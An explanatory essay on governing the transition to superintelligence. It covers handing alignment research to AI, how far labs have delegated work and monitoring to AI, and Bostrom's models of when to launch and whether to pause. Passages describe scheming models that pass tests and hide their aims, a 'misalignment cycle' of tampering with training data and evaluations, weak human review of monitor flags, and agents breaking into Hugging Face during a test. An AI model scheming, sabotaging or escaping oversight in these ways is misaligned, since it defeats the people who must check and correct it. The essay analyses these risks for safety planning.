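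If only a few company executives and politicians have superintelligent AI advisers, it will be hard for anyone else to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to be much wider, with restrictions on dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. Widening access can conflict with other safety measures. Merging all advanced AI projects into one, for example, might stop companies from neglecting safety to win a race, but it would give the people in charge of that project enormous power.

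Developers also have to decide how AI advisers should behave in different situations, which they write down in a document called a model specification. Suppose an AI system is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The specification should set how confident the system has to be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If other countries could verify that the system follows its specification, they could better judge how threatening it is.

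Some opportunities depend on people whose influence will not last. AI researchers could refuse to work for companies or governments whose conduct they find unacceptable, but this gives them leverage only while employers need them. AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code, so researchers who want to use this leverage should probably organise soon.

The evidence that these preparations work is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that Community Notes, which adds written context to misleading posts on the social network X, seems to work better than earlier fact-checking on social media, which often gave only a simple warning. They also cite follow-up research on the experiment in which GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories, suggesting that it did so mainly by presenting relevant facts rather than through a general talent for persuasion. That is encouraging for honest tools. In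 early 2025, however, expert human forecasters still did better than the best language models on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so that comparison is now a poor guide.

None of this shows that AI tools help governments make better decisions in a crisis or help rivals reach agreements they would otherwise miss. Forethought argues for negotiation and verification tools by explaining how they could help, but gives no trial results. The stronger argument for starting now is that many preparations are cheap. For example, a company that promises to add safeguards if its AI passes a danger threshold pays only for the tests until that happens.

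### When it is reasonable to hand over AI research

Giving AI systems the work of building and aligning their successors is the riskiest form of deferral. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* examines an extreme version, in which AI systems do almost all of this work, manage outside threats and make strategic decisions. Four things would have to be true:

1. The systems are not scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while planning to gain power.
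2. They do honest, competent work even on tasks that people cannot check, such as deciding whether a new theory of alignment is right.
3. They make wise decisions when they get little feedback on whether earlier decisions were good.
4. They have enough time, because a rival project could otherwise cause a catastrophe or force them to move too quickly.

If the first systems were good enough, even if imperfect, they could make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors could do the same. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first handover goes badly wrong. If the risk stays at 5% for each new generation, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is about 40%. If every generation halves the risk for the next, that chance is just under 10%. Nobody knows whether such a basin exists or how hard it would be to enter.

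Making each generation trustworthy would also take time. If it took half as much research effort as making that generation more capable, and the company had a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two, progress that would otherwise take two months would take three. The company would then need a one-month lead over careless rivals. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that AI systems with a good start could manage the risks with about a month's lead. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that the hardest part, getting a good start, has already succeeded.

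The same essay recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than necessary, because they are easier to check and control. These systems might be no smarter than leading human experts but could work more than 30 times as fast. Developers could also hand over some tasks and keep others, such as strategic decisions. Even a full handover would leave people in control of long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth, so it defers less to AI than letting superintelligence solve everything. Redwood Research still warns that a rushed handover would be extremely risky, and considers it the best available option only if nobody can gain more time.

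Yudkowsky thinks the plan fails at the second condition. In a LessWrong discussion of Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he argues that people who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't train an AI to produce good research. He imagines a foundation that wrongly believes AGI is decades away and runs an essay contest to find its mistakes. If the judges always give the prize to reassuring essays, an AI trained on their decisions will learn to write reassuring essays.

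Clymer replied that developers could proceed in small steps. An AI that faithfully imitates three months of a top researcher's work could help build and check one that imitates six months, and so on. Critics pointed out that several short pieces of work cannot always replace one long one. Clymer then said he expects developers to train AI mainly on tasks with checkable answers rather than use this exact method, after which the AI would find better methods itself. This leaves Yudkowsky's objection largely unanswered, because good performance on checkable tasks may not carry over to uncheckable ones.

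They agreed more about scheming, which Clymer called the main problem for humans to solve. Developers might detect it, but training a system to stop triggering the detector could teach it to hide its plans. One commenter suggested using the detector only to reject models it flags, then training new ones with different methods. This should be safer, but a weak detector could still let through the models that hide their scheming best.

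Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* proposes another check. Developers could leave out all training data from after 2020, then see whether the AI makes superhuman forecasts and discovers important results. Success would be good evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of honesty, because a scheming AI would also have strong reason to do well.

### How far the companies have gone

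AI companies have already begun delegating AI research to AI while this debate continues. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how much they have delegated. It divides the research into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it.

The companies have delegated most of the first part to AI. By November 2026, AI was writing over 90% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every human workday.

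AI systems also do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that people read at most about one transcript in a million. This covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

A low rate of human review could be acceptable if the monitors worked extremely well. Suppose 1,000 transcripts a week contained serious sabotage and the monitors flagged 95% of them. The other 50 would probably escape notice, and the 950 would be among the 100,000 flags. People who reviewed 50 flags a week at random would find a case of sabotage only about once every two weeks. In practice, other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so how much sabotage people find depends on how well those systems work. Anthropic has said that it did not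 extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review.

People can also respond too slowly even when the monitors work. In one incident, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

The companies have delegated decisions least. People still set the main research goals and approve the release of new models. But in one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only important role was choosing the overall direction. Companies are also under strong pressure to delegate more. Anthropic reports that its AI sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so removing those waits could make them up to five times as fast. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading companies expect to remove people from the process completely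 in 2027 or 2028.

Requiring human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. In a recent trial, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. We don't know how often they would have chosen it without the agent, which weakens the evidence, but the result suggests that someone who approves a decision may not really be making it.

Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system that helps build its successor could pass on its goals by altering the training data, then tamper with the tests that should reveal them. Each generation would be more capable than the last, and so harder to catch. Pistillo and colleagues have not shown that this is happening, but they report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.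 Developers therefore can't yet confirm the first of the four conditions, that the systems are not scheming.

Companies can still use AI for research. If an AI system rewrites a program to run faster, people can measure the speed and check that the output is the same. They have no comparable way to check a judgement that the next model is safe to deploy. Until better tests exist, it makes sense to delegate tasks whose results people can check and keep people in charge of large training runs, new deployments and any weakening of oversight. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but it has not yet said which ones.

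## Choosing when to deploy superintelligence

A company that keeps people in charge of its most important decisions will eventually have to decide when to deploy a superintelligent system. Launch risk, the probability that deploying it at a given date ends in catastrophe, should fall as researchers do more safety work. The rate of safety progress is the proportion by which launch risk falls each year. But waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen in the meantime. The background hazard is the yearly chance of death, or of existential catastrophe, while nobody has deployed superintelligence.

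In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation could kill the patient, but the patient could also die of the disease while waiting for a better surgeon. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because people can stay safe from roulette by not playing, but they would still age if they held off on superintelligence.

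His working paper takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts the interests of everyone who might live in the future. The choice between them affects the best launch date more than almost anything else.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model has only two options, launching immediately or never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

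(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the assumed benefit is so large. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, and the rest still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

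### Waiting for safety progress

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while launch risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400), P the launch risk today, and s the rate of safety progress. For a yearly fall of g, s is −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an s of about 0.105. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is:

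E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P e^(−st)) / m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when launch risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. Someone who starts at 20% risk should wait about eight months, and someone who starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. The table shows some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

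| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

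The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. The 14.3 appears to be a misprint, since the paper's formula gives 31.4.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch of superintelligence. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die during a delay that barely reduces the risk. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful.

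### Impatience and caution

Most people would rather have a good year soon than in the distant future. Economists represent this preference with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as a year today. The 1,400 years with superintelligence then count as 33, and the 40 years without it count as 18. In the now-or-never model, this change alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%.

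Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. With a 50% launch risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

A better quality of life after launch has the opposite effect. If life would be twice as good, immediate launch is again best in the first of these two cases. Discounting can even favour an earlier launch when the improvement is large enough, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But some risks are too high to justify launching immediately, however good life after launch would be. If risk falls by 10% a year and people discount at 3%, waiting is always better above a launch risk of 34%.

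People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom accounts for this caution by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. In his middle case, which he bases on health economics, doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, caution changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, caution lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even fairly cautious people in the model would then launch at a risk of about 21%.

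### Before and after AGI exists

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real one, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", before the easier problems run out. One of his scenarios begins when AGI becomes available. With a 20% launch risk at that point, it works out as follows:

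| Period | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Still falling slowly |

The best time to launch is after 1.3 years, at the end of the second period. Waiting longer would lower launch risk by only about half a percentage point a year, while the average person would have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. With an 80% launch risk, the best pause is 6.3 years.

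Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI is five years away, launch risk is 20%, and safety work would lower it by 5% a year in the meantime. The best choice in the model is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because the windfall lowers risk much faster than the early research does. This assumes that hurrying has no drawbacks and, in particular, doesn't make the resulting system more dangerous.

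The yearly risk of death without superintelligence could change too. If a medical breakthrough cut it to 1 in 1,400, far fewer people would die during a pause. With a 50% launch risk in the scenario above, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely, because drugs need long trials while new weapons might spread quickly. If the risk of death doubled and launch risk were 20%, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months.

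### Letting tests decide

The models so far assume that people know the launch risk, but they won't. In Bostrom's last model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its launch risk at that point, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

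If developers ran just one test at the very start, a pass would lower their estimate from 50%, the average of the seven values, to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date.

Testing lengthens the average wait before launch in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In one scenario, the average wait grows from 1.3 years to 3.2 and launch risk falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, the wait shrinks from 6.3 years to 4.2 and launch risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both, because the delay can be adjusted to the danger the tests reveal.

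These results depend on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. A scheming system might pass every test, which would give people false confidence and could lead them to launch sooner when they should wait.

Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and deploy it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his models don't justify any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire.

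The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for hurrying to reach that point. A month spent testing the real system should usually teach researchers more than a month spent guessing what it will be like. But nobody has observed this safety windfall, and its size in the model is an assumption. Companies that hurry may also have no time left to pause. Bostrom notes that any lead among today's developers is only a few months, shorter than the pause he recommends in many scenarios. And a system can do harm before it is deployed, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

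### A simplified model

The following model is a simplified illustration, not one of Bostrom's. Let m be the background hazard, P the launch risk today and s the rate of safety progress. After a wait of T years:

chance of a good outcome = e^(−mT) × (1 − P e^(−sT))

The first part is the chance that nothing goes wrong during the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. The best waiting time follows in four steps:

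1. Call the launch risk at time T q, so q = P e^(−sT).
2. Waiting a little longer shrinks the first part at a proportional rate of m and raises the second at a proportional rate of sq / (1 − q).
3. The chance of a good outcome is highest when these rates are equal, which happens when q = m / (m + s).
4. The best wait is therefore T = (1/s) × ln(P(m + s) / m). If P is already below m / (m + s), it is best to launch immediately.

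The formula leaves out the value of life before launch and treats all successful launches as equally good. Bostrom's threshold approaches the same m / (m + s) if people don't discount the future and life after launch is vastly better than life before it.

Suppose launch risk is 20% and falls by about 26% a year (s = 0.3). A person with 40 years left to live has a background hazard of 2.5% a year. Humanity's is much lower because it survives the deaths of individuals. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a little under 0.1% a year for existential catastrophes from causes other than AI, so the example uses 0.1%.

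| Wait | Launch risk | Good outcome for an average living person (m = 2.5%) | Good outcome for humanity (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3.2 years | 7.7% | 85% | 92% |
| 13.7 years | 0.3% | 71% | 98% |

The best length of time to wait before launching superintelligence is 3.2 years for the average living person and 13.7 years for humanity. Launching after 3.2 years would lower humanity's chance of a good outcome by six percentage points, while waiting 13.7 years would lower the average living person's chance by 14 points.

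### Whose future counts

The two columns correspond roughly to the person-affecting and impersonal perspectives. Both are based on the same facts about AI and differ only in what counts as a loss during the wait. On the person-affecting view, someone who dies a year before the launch has lost perhaps a thousand years of life. On the impersonal view, that death is still bad but matters far less than the risk of losing all future generations.

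Bostrom argued from an impersonal perspective in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose it about 1% of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by slightly more than one percentage point would make up for that loss.

Binder (2021) modelled the timing problem for humanity as a whole. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the same condition as in step 3 above. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch once that risk reaches about 1%. Even the impersonal view therefore doesn't support waiting forever if the background hazard never disappears, because it would eventually cause a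 catastrophe.

The economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A rich person gains little from a doubled income, so growth alone is a weak reason to risk everyone's life. Longer life is a much stronger reason, because people still value extra years once they are rich. When Jones lets AI reduce mortality as well, the tolerable risk rises greatly.

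The best time to launch also varies among living people. In the simplified model, with the same launch risk and safety progress, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait about four and a half years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for everyone. Grandparents might still choose to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out because children also want their parents to live longer.

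### How fast safety work lowers the risk

The gap between the two perspectives depends on the rate of safety progress, s. If s is 1, so that launch risk falls by 63% a year, the best wait in the simplified model is 2.1 years for the average living person and 5.3 years for humanity. If s is 0.05, an immediate launch is best for the living person and a 46-year wait is best for humanity. Fast safety progress therefore makes the moral disagreement much less important, but nobody knows how fast it will be.

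Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows what this uncertainty means for a planner who also has a deadline. His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The planner wants to keep that risk below roughly 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a rival might catch up.

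Without extra safety work, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the safety limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At Gan's central estimate, halving it once takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The company would therefore need to spend at least 17 of its 30 months on such work. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

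One workable plan is to spend the first months entirely on safety, then develop the AI on the original schedule but up to a year late. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so after a year's delay the company needs only an eighth of its computing power for development work that would originally have taken half, and it can use the rest for more safety research. Even with the lowest productivity at which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

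Gan took most of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. His model still shows a weakness in the advice to build AGI quickly and pause afterwards. A pause stops the danger of building a stronger system but not the danger of operating the one that already exists, so it is safest to do some of the safety work before dangerous systems are running. Bostrom's models do not include any extra danger from an AGI that people have built but not yet deployed.

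### Objections to the life-expectancy argument

Bostrom notes in a footnote that launch risk could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the now-or-never model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain, provided the other 3% got 1,400 years each. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

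Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. His later models include caution and other considerations, though they still leave out much. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. The survivors of the lottery would also end up with far more than its victims, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

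The first reply is right about what the model proves. But launching at a risk of 20% or more can also be optimal in his later models, so a milder version of the objection still applies to them. The appeal to allowing progress is weaker, because deploying superintelligence would also be a choice that a few people imposed on everyone else.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to the whole approach and calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper favours abhorrent in present circumstances. He thinks the paper lets Bostrom promote a reckless policy and then retreat to the claim that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Some readers took the paper as a recommendation. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised its message as "so we should go for it".

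Häggström also argues that the calculations misrepresent what living people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. Many also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom's models count the length and quality of a living person's life, but not their wish for humanity to continue.

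Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that he treats the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He points out that he did the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers, and that governments generally spend far more on living citizens than on the distant future. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't support using the resulting dates as advice, because a planner also has to consider the interests of future generations.

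Even modest concern for those generations can change the launch date a lot. In Bostrom's basic model without discounting, if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, living people do best by launching after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy, they could launch after about 22 years instead, which would halve the risk to 16% and still let them expect to live nearly 700 years.

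Häggström's last objection is that developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch, because it could kill everyone. He is shocked that Bostrom never mentions this. Bostrom's models only calculate which launch date would serve people best, so they can't settle who has the right to choose it. Asking for consent wouldn't remove every conflict, since a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for the people who would die in the meantime. But those people would have a vote, which they wouldn't if a company chose the date on its own.

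## Does management matter as much as timing?

People who disagree about superintelligence often argue about its date. Some want it sooner, and others want it later or never. But two launches on the same date could carry very different risks, depending on what people had done beforehand. The case that management matters as much as timing has three premises:

1. A later launch is safer only if something improves in the meantime, such as alignment methods, laws or treaties.
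2. People can change the rate of safety progress, the order in which technologies arrive and the spread of power without changing the launch date.
3. Few people can change the date, while many can influence how well the world uses the time before it.

If all three are true, planners should judge a delay by what people would do with the extra time. Most planners will also achieve more by improving preparations than by trying to change when the intelligence explosion happens.

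Different writers defend different parts of this argument. Gan relies on the first premise when he argues that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the second when they propose spreading data centres across democratic countries. Bostrom supports the third in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he writes that "Nobody has full control over AGI timelines". He thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, but that company leaders and governments may have a real choice about how long to pause once it exists.

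In his chapter for Transpolitica, David Wood adds that nobody can predict the date, because one unexpected breakthrough could bring it forward. He still considers management urgent, since he expects humans to lose control of events once superintelligence exists.

Faster management can sometimes replace a delay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares the time between important new AI capabilities with the time people need to assess each one and respond. If a new capability arrives every three months and a response takes nine, a government could keep up by slowing AI down threefold or by responding three times as fast. The mismatch doesn't necessarily put anyone in danger, because existing rules may already cover the new capability.

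All this shows that management matters, but not that it matters as much as timing. To find out whether it does, a planner has to compare how much each could change the outcome.

### A test with the waiting formula

The simplified model of launch dates gives the chance of a good outcome as e^(−mT) × (1 − P e^(−sT)), where T is the wait in years, m is the background hazard, P is the launch risk today and s is the rate of safety progress. The table sets m at 2.5%, for an average living person, and P at 20%. It assumes that safety work lowers launch risk by about 26% a year if people use the time well and by about 5% a year if they use it badly. All these numbers are illustrative.

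| Wait | Time well used (s = 0.3) | Time badly used (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 2 years | 84.7% | 77.9% |
| 3 years | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| 5 years | 84.3% | 74.5% |

A three-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome by about five percentage points if people use the time well but lowers it if they use the time badly, a difference of more than eight points. If they use the time well, the chance differs by less than one point between delays of two, three and five years.

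This happens because launch risk depends on the rate of safety progress, s, multiplied by the length of the wait, T. Doubling s lowers launch risk exactly as much as doubling T, but without the extra deaths. At an s of 0.05, it would take 18 years to reach the same launch risk as three years at 0.3. In the model, more than a third of the people alive at the start would have died by then. The formula leaves out the resources needed to speed up safety work, such as money and computing power.

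The finding that a badly used delay is worse than none is less secure, because it depends on the assumed death rate. A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives people 40 more years on average, but it overstates how many will die soon. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 0.8% of humanity a year. At that rate, three badly used years give about an 81% chance of a good outcome, slightly better than launching immediately, and three well-used years give about 90%. The gap between good and bad use is still about nine percentage points.

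Timing matters more if superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Suppose launch risk starts at 95% and people use the time well, with m at 2.5% again. The chance of a good outcome is 5% with no wait, 57% after three years and 74% after ten. The launch date matters more than management here, because faster safety progress can't help people who launch immediately. But management still makes a large difference to those who wait. If they used the ten years badly, their chance of a good outcome would be only 33%.

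These comparisons also depend on how much a planner can change each variable. Someone who could delay the launch by several years but raise s only from 0.28 to 0.30 should usually focus on the launch date. Nobody has a common scale for comparing a year of delay with an improvement in safety research, so whether management matters as much as timing can only be a rough judgement.

Even a successful launch could leave a dictator in permanent control. If one in five successful launches ended that way, and such a future were worth nothing, the value of waiting three well-used years would fall from 85.2% to 68.2% of the best outcome. Waiting longer wouldn't fix this unless people used the time to make a dictatorship less likely.

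Gan's model allows a second test, in which the length of the delay stays the same. Suppose the company in his scenario, which has a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed, first pauses development for 12 months:

- If it spends all its computing power on serving customers during the pause, the chance of losing control falls to about 57%.
- If it continues safety research at the usual level, the chance falls to 40%.
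- If it also moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, the chance falls to 15%.

The 57% comes from applying Gan's formula for pauses, and he reports the other two figures. He took the 40% from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regulated period of development and fitted his model to it. So the three figures are not independent estimates of the risk, but they show how much the way a delay is used could matter.

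### The order in which technologies arrive

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but might be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors developed faster and biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

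The order in which technologies arrive can change the outcome even if the launch date stays the same. Suppose a new weapon arrives two years before a defence against it, and has a 3% chance of killing everyone in each year of the gap. Adding this danger to the simplified model lowers the chance of a good outcome after three well-used years from 85.2% to 80.3%, removing nearly all the benefit of waiting. A research programme that brought the defence forward by two years would restore that benefit without changing the launch date.

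Sometimes the right order requires going faster. Aligned superintelligence could be a defence, for instance by helping doctors counter an engineered plague. A pause on all AI research would also delay defensive systems, which would be harmful if attackers already have what they need. Planners who want to change the order therefore have to treat different kinds of AI differently and have some idea of which dangers will arrive first.

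Later versions of the idea also include safer substitutes for a dangerous technology. Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, suggests prioritising AI that people can understand and that has no autonomy or will of its own. His examples include the "Scientist AI" favoured by Yoshua Bengio and the "Tool AI" favoured by Anthony Aguirre. He expects people who hope that AI will cure ageing to resist any pause unless they have another way to get the cure.

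Wood compares this to clean energy. It is hard to persuade people to give up cheap fossil fuels for the common good, but they need no persuading once clean energy costs less. Similarly, developers might choose safer AI if it delivered the benefits they wanted.

The weak point of the comparison is that AI companies want autonomous systems. They already use agents for much of their own research, and a system that only answered questions would have to compete with those agents. Someone could also turn such a system into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its answers. Wood admits that the analogy oversimplifies, that powerful groups will defend the present approach, and that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw. His suggestion is most promising for uses such as drug discovery, where a system may be valuable without acting on its own.

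### How a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Bostrom considers many of them plausible but gives no probabilities, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. If campaigners' calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public may also ignore their next warning. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause on large, general AI models, replies in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that the danger is already great enough to justify one. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that anyone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible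 one.

Waiting for the best moment to pause has its own risks. Import AI notes that critics might compare Bostrom's late pause to catching a falling knife, because people must time it just right. They may not know how close they are to the danger. Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intelligence and its bad intentions.

In Gan's main scenario, a pause is most useful at the start of the 18-month development period. After about the sixteenth month, a pause does more harm than good, because the system in use is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. If the company moves extra computing power into safety, a pause stays worthwhile for a few weeks longer.

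Gan also tests a case more favourable to waiting, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to start a 12-month pause is then about nine months in, but starting then instead of immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Starting somewhat early does much less harm than missing the last useful moment.

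Pause advocates have also suggested tying a pause to evidence or to unfinished work instead of a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its research and other developers should do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "regulatory pause" that would last until society had completed social and political preparations. Such a pause would end only if the time had been used well, but people could disagree indefinitely about whether the preparations were complete.

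Developers could evade a pause by working in secret or by moving to countries with weaker rules. Under an international agreement, some countries might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. PauseAI replies that authorities could detect some secret projects by tracking chip sales, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep chips from uncooperative states. It also thinks non-state groups probably couldn't gather the resources to train AGI in secret until at least a decade after the big technology companies could build it.

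That last estimate is doubtful unless the pause also covers research into better algorithms. Training efficiency doubles every nine months according to the slower of the two recent estimates. If that continued for ten years, the computing power needed to train a given system would fall about 10,000-fold, and chip controls would have to catch much smaller projects.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an earlier essay in the debate, adds that a pause would make alignment research worse by restricting it to models like GPT-4 or weaker. It also warns that a pause could lead to secret work and a sudden jump in capability. A commenter replied that the essay wrongly assumed advocates wanted a temporary pause by a few countries, when they wanted a stopgap that would make stronger international rules possible. Another participant couldn't see the difference between the two. They differ if governments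 are already negotiating those rules and need time to finish, but not if governments merely hope that a pause will start the talks.

A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Developers might then work more on destructive uses and less on alignment, with less public oversight, and a coup would become easier. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the competition between them. Bostrom accepts that a worldwide agreement with effective inspections and no military exemptions might avoid some of these dangers, but governments would have to let inspectors check some of their most secret projects.

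Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that paused for a year would have four times as much at the end. If it then devoted its usual share of that computing power to capability research, it would complete the 18-month development period in about 11 months.

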